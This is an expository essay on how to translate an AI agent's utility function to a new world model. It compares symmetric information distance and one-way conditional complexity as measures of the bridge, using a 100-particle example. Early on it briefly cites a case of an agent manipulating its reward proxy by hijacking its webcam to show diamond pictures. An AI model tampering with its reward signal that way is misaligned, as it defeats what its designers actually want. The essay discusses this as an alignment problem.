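# Information distance and one-way conditional complexity as measures of a bridge between world models

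## Moving a utility function to a new world model

An agent that plans needs a model of the world and a way to rank the outcomes that the model predicts. In decision theory, the ranking usually comes from a utility function, which gives each state in the model a number for how good it is. If the agent later adopts a better model with different states, the old function has no numbers for them, and the agent needs a map, or bridge, between the two sets of states before it can pursue its goal again. Algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, offers two ways to measure the difference between two descriptions. One is a symmetric distance, based on the information needed to get from each description to the other, and the other measures the information needed in one direction only. Either might be used to judge a bridge, but they often disagree.

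A world model, which AI researchers also call an ontology, is the set of states an agent thinks the world can be in, with rules for how states change and what the agent observes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) takes up the simple case where this set is finite. At each time step the agent acts, the world moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the previous state and the action, and the agent receives an observation with probabilities that depend only on the current state. With n states, m actions and s possible observations, the whole model can be written as m tables of size n × n and one table of size s × n. A utility function U assigns one number to each state.

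Programmers who write a utility function U by hand have to understand the states they assign numbers to, and a capable agent will outgrow a model they can understand. Here the old model, O₀, is the one in which the programmers wrote U, and the new model, O₁, is the richer one that replaces it. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. A quantum model may not have atoms among its basic objects, and U would then be undefined on the new states. This is different from the agent being unsure, at least in the ordinary sense, of what it wants.

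One solution is to define utility over observations, since the agent's sensors stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment, and a reward signal is a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. *Ontology identification problem*, an Arbital encyclopedia article on AI alignment, gives an example. An agent that wants its webcam to show pictures of diamonds can build a device that takes over the webcam and plays it those pictures. The goal therefore has to refer to states of the world, and the new model has different states.

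### Why the map runs from new to old

The direction of the bridge follows from what U accepts. U takes an old state and returns a number. The agent now plans in the new model, so what it has in hand is a new state s. It needs a function φ that takes s and returns an old state, and the translated utility of s is

U(φ(s)).

The function should go from the new model to the old one so that it covers every state the agent can now think of, though it sends many of them to the same old state. Suppose the old model has 101 states and the new one has a million. A function that sends each old state to one new state reaches at most 101 of the million, and the agent would have no value for the others.

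In the general case, de Blanc lets φ return a probability distribution over old states, which helps when a new state falls between two old ones. The bridge is then a table with one column for each new state, and the translated utility of a new state s is the average of U weighted by the entries in its column.

The standard illustration is an agent whose only task is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond can be defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. In Arbital's version, the old model is atomic physics without nuclei, and it stores each carbon atom as a token of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function U counts the tokens of type 6 whose list consists of four other tokens of type 6. After the agent learns nuclear physics, its states contain protons, neutrons and electrons,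 but no tokens of type 6.

The common-sense repair is to read "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons". The bridge φ takes a state of the nuclear model, writes a token of type 6 for every nucleus with six protons, and adds a bond wherever two atoms share electrons in the right way. U then runs on the result exactly as the programmers wrote it. Because the interpretation is done entirely by φ, a mistake in φ is as dangerous as a mistake in U.

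An agent without a bridge can go wrong even when its utility function stays well defined. Arbital describes an agent that considers only universes of classical atoms. After the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest such universe that fits them contains an enormous computer, built of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent accepts this absurd model and, with its goal unchanged, tries to make diamond in the supposed universe outside the computer.

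Two kinds of ignorance might stop a person from writing φ by hand. The person may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, since a carbon nucleus contains six protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks may have parts that nobody has found. Or the person may know this but be unable to locate diamond in the agent's model, whose internal format no human designed. U would also need a bridge if the agent found a more efficient way to represent diamonds. According to Arbital, a real agent would probably do this long before it discovered new physics.

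The hard part is choosing a bridge φ. Any function from new states to old states makes U(φ(s)) well defined, and with n₀ old states and n₁ new ones there are n₀ to the power n₁ such functions. One of them treats nuclei with seven protons as carbon atoms, so an agent that valued carbon and used this function would pursue nitrogen instead. To choose, de Blanc looks for the φ under which each model best simulates the other, a procedure he calls ad hoc and intractable for large models. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's internal variables must be a function of another's, for two agents that already agree in their predictions. Algorithmic information theory could offer a more general approach, because it assigns a number of bits to any pair of descriptions.

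### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. It applies to any finite object, given a fixed way to encode the object as bits. It also extends to functions, where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f.

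Regular strings have short programs. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi bound the complexity of a string of n zeros by log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n plus a constant. For a million zeros, that is about 29 bits plus the constant. The same bound holds for the first million binary digits of π, although they look like noise, because a fixed program can generate them from n.

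A program can always contain x and print it, so K(x) is at most the length of x plus a constant. Most strings cannot be compressed much below their length, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that at least a fraction 1 − 2^(−c) of the strings of length n have complexity n − c or more. For n = 100 and c = 10, this means that more than 99.9 per cent of 100-bit strings have a complexity of at least 90.

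The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition fixes one universal computer, a machine that can simulate every other. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x, which is longer by an amount that depends on the compiler and not on x. The same works with the languages swapped, so complexities in the two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits for all x, which is what "up to a constant" means. Universality alone doesn't guarantee such a bound, because, as *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) points out, a machine that requires every program to be written twice in a row can also simulate every other machine, yet it doubles all complexities. The fixed computer must therefore give complexities that exceed those of any other computer by at most a constant. It also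 reads only programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. The older "plain" complexity drops this requirement and is slightly smaller.

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. K(old|new) is therefore the length of the shortest program that recovers the old description from the new one, and K(new|old) is the length of the shortest program that produces the new description from the old. When y is empty, K(x|y) is just K(x). The choice of computer again matters only up to a constant. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010) note in *Information Distance* that, for every other machine F, the universal machine's value exceeds F's by at most a constant c_F that does not depend on either string. They then combine the two directions into the information distance, which is the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x).

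The mutual information, I(x:y) = K(x) − K(x|y), is the number of bits y supplies about x. If x and y are 1,000-bit strings that are random except that both begin with the same 300 bits, K(x) is about 1,000. Given y, a program only has to specify the last 700 bits of x, so K(x|y) is about 700 and the mutual information is about 300. In general, y contains as much information about x as x does about y.

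That symmetry holds only "up to a logarithmic term", so the error may grow with the strings, but no faster than the logarithm of their length. For strings of a million bits, that is around 20 bits, give or take a constant factor. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the symmetry holds up to a constant if the input is the shortest program for y instead of y itself. The difference arises because the length of that program is K(y), and specifying K(y) to someone who already has y can take about as many bits as the logarithm of the length of y.

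We wouldn't need to state K(y) separately if a program could compute it from y, but no program computes K. If one did, a second program could go through strings one by one, compute the complexity of each, and output the first whose complexity is at least m. This second program would contain little besides the number m, so it would be roughly log m bits long. But its output would have complexity at least m, which is a contradiction when m is large.

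K can still be approximated from above. In Vitányi's construction for plain complexity, a computer runs every program up to a little more than the length of x for t steps each, and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. As t grows, this length falls and eventually reaches the true value. No test can determine when it has done so, since a shorter program that prints x may still be running.

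For bridges, this means that a small K is easier to prove than a large one. A short program proves that K is small, but a long search that finds no short program does not prove that K is large. Claims that K is large usually rest on counting, which shows that most strings in some set are complex without proving that any particular one is. People do estimate K with ordinary file compressors, and Vitányi accepts this for natural data on the assumption that the data contain no elaborate hidden mathematical constructs such as the digits of π. That assumption is less safe for world models, because a simulated world with short laws and a simple starting state can pass through states that no compressor will shorten.

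### A hundred particles

In a discussion of bridges, x and y can stand for two descriptions of one state, such as the old and new models' descriptions of a room at noon, or for two whole models, each written out with its states and rules. The notation K(old|new) is the same in both cases, so the writer has to specify which is meant each time.

A small example shows the difference. The new model describes a box of 100 particles, each either up or down, and lists them in order as 100 bits, so it has 2^100 states, about 1.27 × 10^30. The old model records only how many particles are up, so it has 101 states, 0 to 100, and seven bits are enough to write any of them. The old model is related to the new one roughly as temperature is related to the motions of atoms.

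The right bridge here is obviously the map φ that adds up the bits. It is a coarse-graining, a many-to-one map that keeps some distinctions and drops the rest. Suppose the programmers wanted as many particles up as possible and set U(k) = k. A new state with 53 particles up then has utility 53, whichever 53 they are. The realisers of an old state are the new states that φ sends to it. The count 100 has one realiser, 99 has a hundred, and 50 has about 10^29.

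Almost every state of the new model has a complexity close to 100 bits, by the counting argument above. For a box of a million particles, the figure is close to a million bits. The new model as a whole has a much lower complexity if a simple rule governs how the particles flip, because a short program can then state the rule and the number of particles. The length of that program grows only with the logarithm of the number of particles.

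A hundred bits is little by the standards of this theory. Vitányi criticises published estimates of complexities below about 20 bits because they ignore a constant that he puts far above 100 bits. The figures for 100 particles are best read as an illustration of what happens with n particles as n grows, when a list takes about n bits, a count takes about log n, and the constants become negligible.

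The obvious bridge, which adds up the bits, is one of 101^(2^100) functions from lists of 100 bits to counts between 0 and 100. Another counts the particles that are down, and an agent that used it would work against its own goal. A third counts the ups among the first fifty particles and doubles the result, which is often nearly right. Most of the rest are arbitrary tables that assign each list a number with no pattern. All of these functions make U(φ(s)) well defined. K(old|new) is the length of the shortest program that computes the count from the list, and K(new|old) is the length of the shortest program that computes the list from the count. Which of these, if either, distinguishes the obvious bridge from the other functions?

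## Information distance and why it is called universal

Bennett and colleagues did not begin with the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x). They began with a single program that can turn x into y and also turn y into x, and they took the distance between two strings to be the length of the shortest program of this kind. The formula with the larger of the two conditional complexities came out of a theorem about that length. If U is the fixed universal computer, the program p has to satisfy

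U(p, x) = y and U(p, y) = x.

The conversion leaves the program p unchanged, like a catalyst in a chemical reaction. The program also has to work without a signal indicating the direction of conversion, since the computer receives only p and one of the two strings.

A program that converts x to y and y to x must be at least as long as the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x), because it does each conversion. The shortest such program is at most slightly longer than the sum of the two, because we can join the shortest programs for the two directions and add a little code to tell x from y. It is harder to determine how much code the two directions can share.

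The choice of U needs more care here than for K. *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance* (Bauwens, 2020) describes a computer that copies the first bit of every program into its output and then runs the rest of the program. Its conditional complexities are within a constant of the best possible, yet it has no program that converts back and forth between two strings with different first bits. The definition therefore requires a U on which two-way programs are also as short as possible, up to a constant, and such computers exist.

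### Two random strings

Let x and y be independent random strings of n bits. Neither helps to produce the other, so K(x|y) and K(y|x) are both about n. The bitwise exclusive-or of x and y, written x⊕y, has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If x is 10110 and y is 01100, then x⊕y is 11010. Flipping the bits of x at the positions marked 1 gives y, and flipping the same positions in y gives x. One program of about n bits can therefore convert either string into the other, while two separate programs would total about 2n bits.

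This also works for strings that share a part. Suppose x is uv and y is vw, where u, v and w are independent random blocks of 100 bits. Each string lacks 100 bits of the other, and u⊕w supplies them in either direction. The program must also determine which string it has, since the shared block comes last in x and first in y. For this it can store one position where x and y differ and the bit that x has there.

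When one direction needs more information than the other, no single string can be the shortest program for both. Suppose x has 100 random bits and y has 300, all independent, and y = uv, where u is the first 100 bits of y. Getting x from y takes the 100 bits of x⊕u. Getting y from x takes the same 100 bits plus the 200 bits of v. The longer program contains the shorter one, so a two-way program needs about 300 bits, while the two conditional complexities add up to 400.

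### The Conversion Theorem

Bennett and colleagues proved that the two directions can share this much for any pair of strings. Let K(x|y) = k₁ and K(y|x) = k₂, with k₁ ≤ k₂. Then there are a string d of k₂ − k₁ bits and a program q of about k₁ bits such that q turns xd (x followed by d) into y and y back into xd. In the last example, d is v and q is essentially x⊕u. If x is a coarse description of y, d holds detail that x leaves out. More precisely, the length of q is k₁ + K(k₁, k₂) plus a constant, where K(k₁, k₂) is the number of bits needed to specify the two numbers and grows like the logarithm of k₂.

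The proof builds a graph, a set of points with lines (edges) between some of them, and colours the edges. The points are strings.

1. **List the pairs.** A computer starts with only the numbers k₁ and k₂. It runs all programs of up to k₂ bits on all inputs, a little at a time. It writes down a pair (a, b) once it has found a program of at most k₁ bits that turns b into a and one of at most k₂ bits that turns a into b. The list never ends, but every pair that qualifies turns up sooner or later, and (x, y) is one of them.

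2. **Draw the edges.** For each pair, the computer draws an edge between ad and b, where d is a label of k₂ − k₁ bits. It uses the first label for the first 2^(k₁) pairs that begin with a given a, the second label for the next 2^(k₁) pairs, and so on. The labels cannot run out. At most 2^(k₂) programs of the permitted length work on a, so a begins at most 2^(k₂) pairs.

3. **Colour the edges.** The labels spread the edges that belong to a over many points, so each point ad gets at most 2^(k₁) of them. A string b also has at most 2^(k₁) edges as the second member of a pair, because at most 2^(k₁) programs of the shorter kind work on b. Since a string can play both roles, no point has more than 2 × 2^(k₁) edges. The computer gives each new edge the first colour that no edge at either end already has. It never needs more than 4 × 2^(k₁) colours, and k₁ + 2 bits are enough to name one.

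4. **Write the program.** The program q consists of k₁, k₂ and the colour of the edge between xd and y. Given either of these two strings, it redraws the graph in the same order until an edge of that colour appears at the string, and outputs the string at the other end. No two edges at a point have the same colour, so it finds the right edge.

To convert between x and y, a program needs d as well as q. Given x, it appends d and follows the edge to y. Given y, it follows the edge to xd and removes d. Its input is not marked as x or y, so it searches for an edge of the right colour both at the input and at the input followed by d, and takes the first one it finds. This edge is the right one only if no earlier edge at x, xd, y or yd has the same colour. Bennett and colleagues therefore choose a colour for each edge that no earlier edge at any of these four points has, which doubles the number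 of colours and adds one bit to q.

The lengths now add up. The program contains about k₁ bits for the colour, k₂ − k₁ bits for d, and the cost of specifying k₁ and k₂, which makes k₂ bits plus a logarithmic term. No two-way program can be shorter than k₂. The length of the shortest one is therefore

E(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)},

up to a logarithmic term. For k₁ and k₂ of around a million, that term is at most some 57 bits plus a constant.

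The theorem sets no limit on running time, and the program may have to rebuild an astronomically large graph. The result therefore does not rule out one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

The proof also gives no reason to think the program expresses a meaningful relation between x and y. The colour identifies an edge by its place in a list. Given some third string, the same program outputs whatever string is at the other end of that string's edge of the same colour, if it has one. A bridge has to give sensible results for every new state, so a short program that converts between one old state and one new state in both directions doesn't guarantee that a good bridge exists.

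### How exact the equality is

The logarithmic term is there because q has to contain k₁ and k₂. With plain complexity, where programs need not mark their own end, the term disappears. In Bauwens's proof, the computer draws an edge between any two strings whose plain conditional complexities are both below n. Each point then has fewer than 2^n edges, so 2^(n+1) colours are enough, and each colour can be named by its own string of n + 1 bits. That string is the program, and the computer works out n from its length. Vitányi (2017), in *Exact Expression For Information Distance*, had already reached this result as a special case of a theorem about sets. The shortest program that computes a whole set of m strings from any one member, given m, is at most about log m bits longer than the largest of the conditional complexities, and infinitely many sets need that many extra bits.

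Self-delimiting programs are harder to handle because programs of all lengths compete for the same space. A program of L bits takes up a fraction 2^(−L) of all infinite bit sequences, those that begin with it. Different programs that run on the same input must not share any of these sequences, so their fractions can add up to at most 1. In 1998 Bennett and colleagues guessed that the logarithmic term probably could not be reduced to a constant, though they had not looked for a counterexample. M. M. Hassan Mahmud then claimed in *On Universal Transfer Learning* (2009) that the equality does hold up to a constant.

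Bauwens (2019) showed in *Information Distance Revisited* that this claim is false. Alexander Shen had told him of an error in Mahmud's proof, caused by a subtle point in the definition of the distance, and Shen later simplified the proof that the equality fails. The argument uses a game in which Alice puts weights on edges between strings, and the weights at any one string may not add up to more than a small limit. For every weight, Bob has to reserve an unbroken stretch of the budget at least as large as the weight, and the stretches at any one string must not overlap. Alice starts with many tiny weights, which leave Bob's reservations scattered, and then moves on to larger ones. Eventually every stretch of the size she asks for is partly in use, so Bob loses even though her weights add up to only a small fraction of the budget. If Alice's strategy is computable, then for any constant there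 are pairs of strings for which the length of the shortest two-way program exceeds E by more than that constant.

The gap is small. In the 2020 paper, Bauwens proves that for every n there are two n-bit strings for which the gap is at least of the order of log log n, which is only about 4 for strings of a million bits. For strings of any length, the gap is at most of the order of log log K(x,y), where K(x,y) is the complexity of the two strings together. If both strings have n bits and E is at least 1.01 log n, the gap is at most a constant. The 2019 paper had required 6 log n. For two strings of a million bits, the gap can therefore exceed a constant only if they are within about 20 bits of each other. The descriptions of two world models would usually be much further apart, so the correction makes no practical difference for them.

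Bauwens shows that E(x,y), the larger of the two conditional complexities, also equals, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability that a single random sequence of bits, used as a program, turns x into y and also turns y into x. The two computations may stop reading the sequence at different points.

### The sum of the two directions

Adding the two directions, K(x|y) + K(y|x), also makes conditional complexity symmetric. For two independent random strings of n bits, the sum is 2n, twice the length of the exclusive-or that converts between them. Up to logarithmic terms, the sum ranges from E, when one of the two complexities is zero, to 2E, when they are equal.

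The sum K(x|y) + K(y|x) has a use in the physics of computation. A reversible computer can undo each of its steps, so it can't simply erase anything. If it turns x into y without keeping the program, it has to take in about K(y|x) bits at the start and has about K(x|y) bits of garbage left at the end. Bennett and colleagues show that the smallest possible total of bits taken in and left over equals the sum, up to a logarithmic term. They credit this measure to Wojciech Zurek, one of the paper's five authors. If the computer keeps its program, the shortest reversible program is as long as the shortest two-way program, up to a constant. To show this, they have the computer turn x into y while recording every step, copy y, and run the steps backwards to clear the record. The computer then uses the same program to compute x from y, cancels the original x against the new one, and runs those steps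 backwards too.

Under both the sum and the max, about 2^d strings lie within distance d of x, apart from lower-order corrections. If x is random and we count only strings of the same length, there are still about 2^d under the max, but only about 2^(d/2) under the sum. A random x is about as complex as a string of its length can be, so K(x|y) is at least about K(y|x) for any y of that length. If their sum is at most d, K(y|x) is therefore at most about d/2.

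The choice between the sum and the max matters little for most bridges. If a short program computes the old description from the new one, K(old|new) is close to zero, so the sum and the max are nearly equal.

### The smallest admissible distance

There are many other ways to measure how different two strings are. The Hamming distance, for example, counts the positions at which two strings of the same length differ. If the strings are black-and-white photographs, a photograph and its negative differ in every pixel, although they look alike to us. Bennett and colleagues ask which distance would pick up every similarity that a computer could find. They call a distance D admissible if it meets these conditions:

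- D(x,y) is zero when x and y are the same string, and positive otherwise.
- D(x,y) = D(y,x), which is symmetry.
- D(x,z) is at most D(x,y) + D(y,z), the triangle inequality.
- A computer can approximate D(x,y) from above, by estimates that fall towards the true value, as it can for K.
- For each x, the sum of 2^(−D(x,y)) over all strings y other than x is at most 1.

The last condition limits how many strings can be close to x. Each string within distance d adds at least 2^(−d) to the sum, so there can be at most 2^d of them. This excludes the trivial distance that is 1 for any two different strings.

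Hamming distance fails the same test, because for pictures with n pixels the sum is (3/2)^n − 1, which is more than 1 when n is at least 2. In *Normalized Information Distance*, Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008) fix this by measuring distance as the length of a message that lists the positions where the pictures differ. If m of n pixels differ, the message is m log n + 2 log n + 4 log log n + 2 bits long. For a thousand differences in a million pixels, that is about 20,000 bits.

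The main theorem is that E is the smallest admissible distance, up to a constant. For every admissible distance D there is a number c such that E(x,y) is at most D(x,y) + c for all strings x and y. E is called universal because it makes two strings close whenever some admissible distance does. Under the repaired Hamming distance, a photograph of a million pixels is about 20 million bits from its negative. Under E they are a constant apart, because a short program can invert every pixel.

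We first check that E is itself admissible. It is symmetric by definition, and a computer can approximate it from above because it can do so for K. For the triangle inequality, suppose K(z|x) is the larger of the two complexities between x and z. A computer can get from x to z by running the shortest program from x to y and then the shortest program from y to z. Each program marks its own end, so the computer can tell where the first one stops. K(z|x) is therefore at most K(y|x) + K(z|y) plus a constant, so it is at most E(x,y) + E(y,z) plus that constant. Adding the constant to the distance between any two different strings removes the error, because the left side of the inequality then grows by one constant and the right side by two.

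Plain complexity gave the more exact two-way program, but the distance it defines does not satisfy the triangle inequality up to a constant. The plain distance from the empty string to x is about the plain complexity of x, and the plain distance from x to an encoding of the pair (x, y) is at most about the plain complexity of y. If the inequality held up to a constant, the plain complexity of a pair would exceed the sum of the two separate complexities by at most a constant, but Bauwens points out that it can exceed the sum by more than any constant.

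E satisfies the condition on the sum. For a given x, none of the shortest programs that turn x into the various strings y is a prefix of another, so by the Kraft inequality the sum of 2^(−K(y|x)) over all y is at most 1. Since E(x,y) is never smaller than K(y|x), the sum of 2^(−E(x,y)) is also at most 1.

It remains to show that no admissible distance D is smaller than E by more than a constant. We fix x and build a decoder, a program that receives x and a codeword and outputs a string y. The decoder computes falling estimates of D(x,y) for all y in parallel. Each time the estimate for some y reaches a new, lower whole number m, the decoder reserves a codeword of m + 1 bits for that y. If m is the lowest number reached for y, the codewords for y take up at most 2^(−m) ≤ 2^(−D(x,y)) of the codeword space. By the last condition, the total over all y is at most 1, so there is always room if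 the decoder takes each new codeword from the smallest free stretch that is large enough. Bob cannot use this method in the game, because each of his stretches has to be free at two strings at once. The decoder followed by the last codeword for y is a program that turns x into y, so K(y|x) is at most D(x,y) plus a constant.

The same argument with the strings exchanged shows that K(x|y) is at most D(y,x) plus a constant, and D(y,x) equals D(x,y) because D is symmetric. Both conditional complexities are therefore at most D(x,y) plus a constant, and so is E(x,y), the larger of the two. The argument does not use the triangle inequality for D, and Bauwens notes that E remains the smallest if we drop that condition.

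The constant can be large because it includes the length of the decoder, which contains a program that approximates D. If D relies on a megabyte of stored facts about photographs, the theorem allows E to exceed D by about eight million bits.

Universality also has a drawback when choosing a bridge. In the box of 100 particles, the number of ups, k, and the number of downs, 100 − k, are only a constant apart under E, because one subtraction turns either into the other. By the triangle inequality, any new state is about equally far from both counts. The conditional complexities in each direction are also the same for both counts, up to a constant. So neither E nor one-way complexity distinguishes the right bridge from its opposite.

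### Symmetry as an assumption

The proof that E is smallest uses symmetry only once, to replace D(y,x) with D(x,y). The steps before that show that K(y|x) is, up to a constant, the smallest of all functions f(x,y) that a computer can approximate from above and for which the sum of 2^(−f(x,y)) over y is at most 1 for each x. One-way complexity is therefore universal too, among measures that need not be symmetric. The theorem about E gives a reason to prefer E to one-way complexity only if we already want a symmetric measure.

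Bennett and colleagues want a symmetric distance because K(y|x) is small whenever y is the empty string, even if x is long and random, and we would not call such strings close. This is a judgement about what "distance" should mean. Symmetry is reasonable for comparing two photographs, where neither has a special role. In a bridge, the two models have different roles because the old model has a utility function defined on its states and the new model does not.

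Vitányi and colleagues allow asymmetric distances but require the limit on neighbours to hold in both directions. The sum of 2^(−D(x,y)) must be at most 1 over all y for each x, and over all x for each y. E is still the smallest admissible distance, up to an additive constant, because the first bound implies that K(y|x) is at most D(x,y) plus a constant, and the second implies the same for K(x|y).

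One-way complexity meets only one of these two limits. Let D(new,old) be K(old|new), the length of the shortest program that recovers the old description from the new one. For a fixed new description, the sum of 2^(-D(new,old)) over all old descriptions is at most 1. For a fixed old description, the sum over all new descriptions is infinite, because a short program can recover the old description from infinitely many strings, such as all those that begin with a self-delimiting copy of it. The second limit would allow at most 2^d new descriptions within d bits of any one old description, but a coarse-graining by design sends a great many new states to the same old state.

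## Why a good coarse-graining is far away under the symmetric distance

A short program can compute the number of particles that are up from the full list, but the number doesn't determine which ones are up. Vitányi and colleagues give a simpler example. A short instruction turns the *Mona Lisa* into a blank canvas, while turning a blank canvas into the *Mona Lisa* takes a description of the whole painting. Since E is the larger of the two program lengths, the distance between the canvas and the painting is about the complexity of the painting. The same applies to an old model that leaves out detail, and we can calculate its distance from the detailed one.

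### The difference between the two directions

Consider a program that outputs both descriptions of a state. It can produce the new description first and compute the old one from it, or do this the other way round. By the symmetry of information, both routes are about as short as the shortest program for the pair. Up to a logarithmic term, then,

K(new) + K(old|new) = K(old) + K(new|old),

and moving terms across gives

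K(new|old) − K(old|new) = K(new) − K(old).

Up to a logarithmic term, the difference between the two directions therefore depends only on how complex each description is by itself. If the new description is more complex than the old one by more than that term, K(new|old) is larger than K(old|new), so E equals K(new|old), the number of bits needed to supply the detail that the old description leaves out.

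We can also write K(new|old) as K(new) − I(new:old), where I is the mutual information. For a fixed new description, E is therefore smallest for the old description that supplies the most bits about the new one, whether or not anyone cares about those bits.

The identity has a physical counterpart. By Landauer's principle, a computer must release a minimum amount of heat for every random bit it erases, and in principle it can recover the same amount for every random bit it takes in. A computer that turns the new description into the old one as efficiently as possible erases K(new|old) bits and takes in K(old|new), so the heat it releases is proportional to the difference. If it instead erased the new description and built the old one from random bits, the heat would be proportional to K(new) − K(old). Bennett and colleagues credit Zurek with noticing that the two amounts agree up to a logarithmic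 term.

The identity also holds between two whole models, not just between two descriptions of one state, but the model with more states is not always the more complex one. Suppose the old model contains a table of ten thousand measured melting points, and the new model has short laws that determine the true melting points but not the random errors in the measurements. If the errors take more bits to write down than the new laws do, the old model is more complex and E equals K(old|new), which consists mostly of the bits needed to reproduce the errors.

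### Four descriptions of the box

For a typical state of the 100-particle box with 50 particles up, the new description is the list of 100 bits. We compare it with four old descriptions that programmers might have used: the full list, the states of the first 50 particles, the number of particles that are up, and nothing. Every program also receives the total number of particles, so it needs no bits to specify it.

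A short program gets each of the four from the list. It copies the whole list, copies the first half, adds up the bits or outputs nothing. K(old|new) is a small constant in all four cases, so E depends on the cost of going back:

- **Full list.** Nothing is missing, so E is a constant, which we count as 0.
- **First 50 particles.** The other 50 bits are missing, and the first half gives almost no help with them, so E is about 50.
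- **Number up.** About 10^29 lists have exactly 50 particles up. A program can put them in order and pick out the right one by its number, which takes log₂ of 10^29 bits, or 96.35 with the exact figure. Grünwald and Vitányi use the same description of a string, by its number of ones and its place among the strings with that many ones. For a typical list, no program that is given the count can do noticeably better.
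- **Nothing.** The program has to supply the whole list, so E is about 100.

| Old description | Cost of computing it from the list | E for 100 particles | E for n particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | constant | 0 | 0 |
| First half of the particles | constant | 50 | n/2 |
| Number up | constant | 96 | n − ½ log₂ n − 0.33 |
| Nothing | constant | 100 | n |

E ranks the full list first and the count third, almost tied with no description at all. But the count is what the programmers used in U and what a bridge has to preserve. A description that records only the first four particles would also be about 96 bits from the list, so under E it is as good as the count.

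Even if we already know that we want a count, E barely helps us find the right one. Suppose we build a bridge by sending each list to the number between 0 and 100 that is closest to it under E. A program given the wrong number can ignore it and print the list in about 100 bits, while a program given the right number needs about 96. All 101 numbers are therefore between about 96 and 100 bits from the list, apart from constants, and the right one is closer by at most about four bits.

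Even this small advantage is doubtful. The figure of 100 bits for "nothing" treats the list as incompressible, but a program could state that exactly half the particles are up and then give the list's position among the 10^29 such lists. This saves 3.65 bits but takes a few extra instructions. When exactly half the particles are up, a program can state the count itself in a constant number of bits, so being given it helps very little.

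Constants matter less when there are more particles, so the last column of the table is useful. The formula for the count uses the approximation that n particles have 2^n/√(πn/2) states in which exactly half the particles are up. It also holds to within a bit or so for other counts that a random state is likely to have. With a million particles, the first half is 500,000 bits from the list, the count is about 999,990 and nothing is 1,000,000. No reasonable constant could reverse the order of the first half and the count. But the gap between the count and nothing is only about 10 bits, and it reaches 100 bits only when n is 2^200, or about 10^60. In practice, the count and nothing are about equally far from the list under E at every size.

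### Counting the realisers

The count's low ranking is not specific to the box or the max. Suppose the bridge sends N new states, its realisers, to some old state, and let D be any admissible distance. Admissibility requires, among other things, that the sum of 2^(−D) over all strings other than the old state's description be at most 1. A realiser at a distance of less than log₂ N − 1 contributes more than 2/N to this sum, so if half or more of the realisers were that close, the sum would exceed 1. More than half of them are therefore at a distance of log₂ N − 1 or more.

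The same argument shows that fewer than one realiser in a thousand is closer than log₂ N − 10. Of the 10^29 lists with 50 particles up, more than half are at least 95.35 bits from the count, and more than 99.9 per cent are at least 86.35 bits from it. These figures contain no unknown constants. The argument uses only the limit on the sum, so it applies to the max, the repaired Hamming distance and any other admissible distance. Bauwens's looser condition for plain complexity allows at most c × 2^d strings closer than d, for some constant c, which lowers the bound by log₂ c.

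E comes close to this bound if the bridge is simple. A program that knows the old state can list its realisers in order and needs about log₂ N bits to pick one, so most realisers are log₂ N from their old state under E, give or take a constant. They are also about that far from one another. Bennett and colleagues show that if a short program can list a set of 2^d strings, almost all pairs in the set are at least d apart, up to a logarithmic term. Two typical lists with 50 particles up have the same utility, yet they are about as far from each other as each is from the count.

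The distance between a state and its old description also varies a great deal under the same bridge. With all 100 particles up, N is 1 and E is about 0. For typical lists, E is 6.6 bits with 99 up, 44 with 90 up, 78 with 75 up, and 96 with 50 up. A list with 50 up can be closer if it has a pattern, such as alternating up and down. These differences don't reflect whether the bridge is right, since it adds up the bits correctly every time. They don't reflect utility either, because the count is as close to the list when every particle is down as when every particle is up.

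If N counts the microscopic states that share one temperature, pressure and so on, its logarithm is the physical entropy of the old state. Bennett and colleagues give the example of melting ice, which gains about 3.8 bits of entropy per molecule at 0 °C. A gram of water has about 3.3 × 10^22 molecules, so the description "a gram of liquid water at 0 °C" is some 10^23 bits further from a typical state that fits it than "a gram of ice at 0 °C" is from one of its own, because molecules in a liquid can be arranged in more ways. It would be strange to conclude that "ice" is a much better concept than "water", or that an agent should find one harder to carry over to a new model than the other.

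### What the two-way program discards

The Conversion Theorem shows that the extra bits are in the string d, one of the two parts of its program. The computer uses the other part, q, in both directions. It adds d when converting to the more complex description and erases d when converting back. In a bridge, d is the detail that the old model ignores.

In a box with four particles, there are six lists with two particles up. In numerical order they are 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 and 1100. Counting from 0, the list 1001 is number 3, or 011 in binary. The new description is 1001, the old one is "2", and d is 011. The program q contains instructions for listing all strings with a given number of ones and for finding a string's place in that order. Given "2" and 011, it outputs 1001. Given 1001, it outputs "2" and 011, and erasing 011 leaves the old description.

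For 100 particles, the instructions in q stay the same while d grows to 97 bits, so d makes up nearly all of the two-way program. The bridge φ never needs d, because it only maps new to old and U depends only on the count. E therefore penalizes a good bridge for exactly the information it is supposed to discard.

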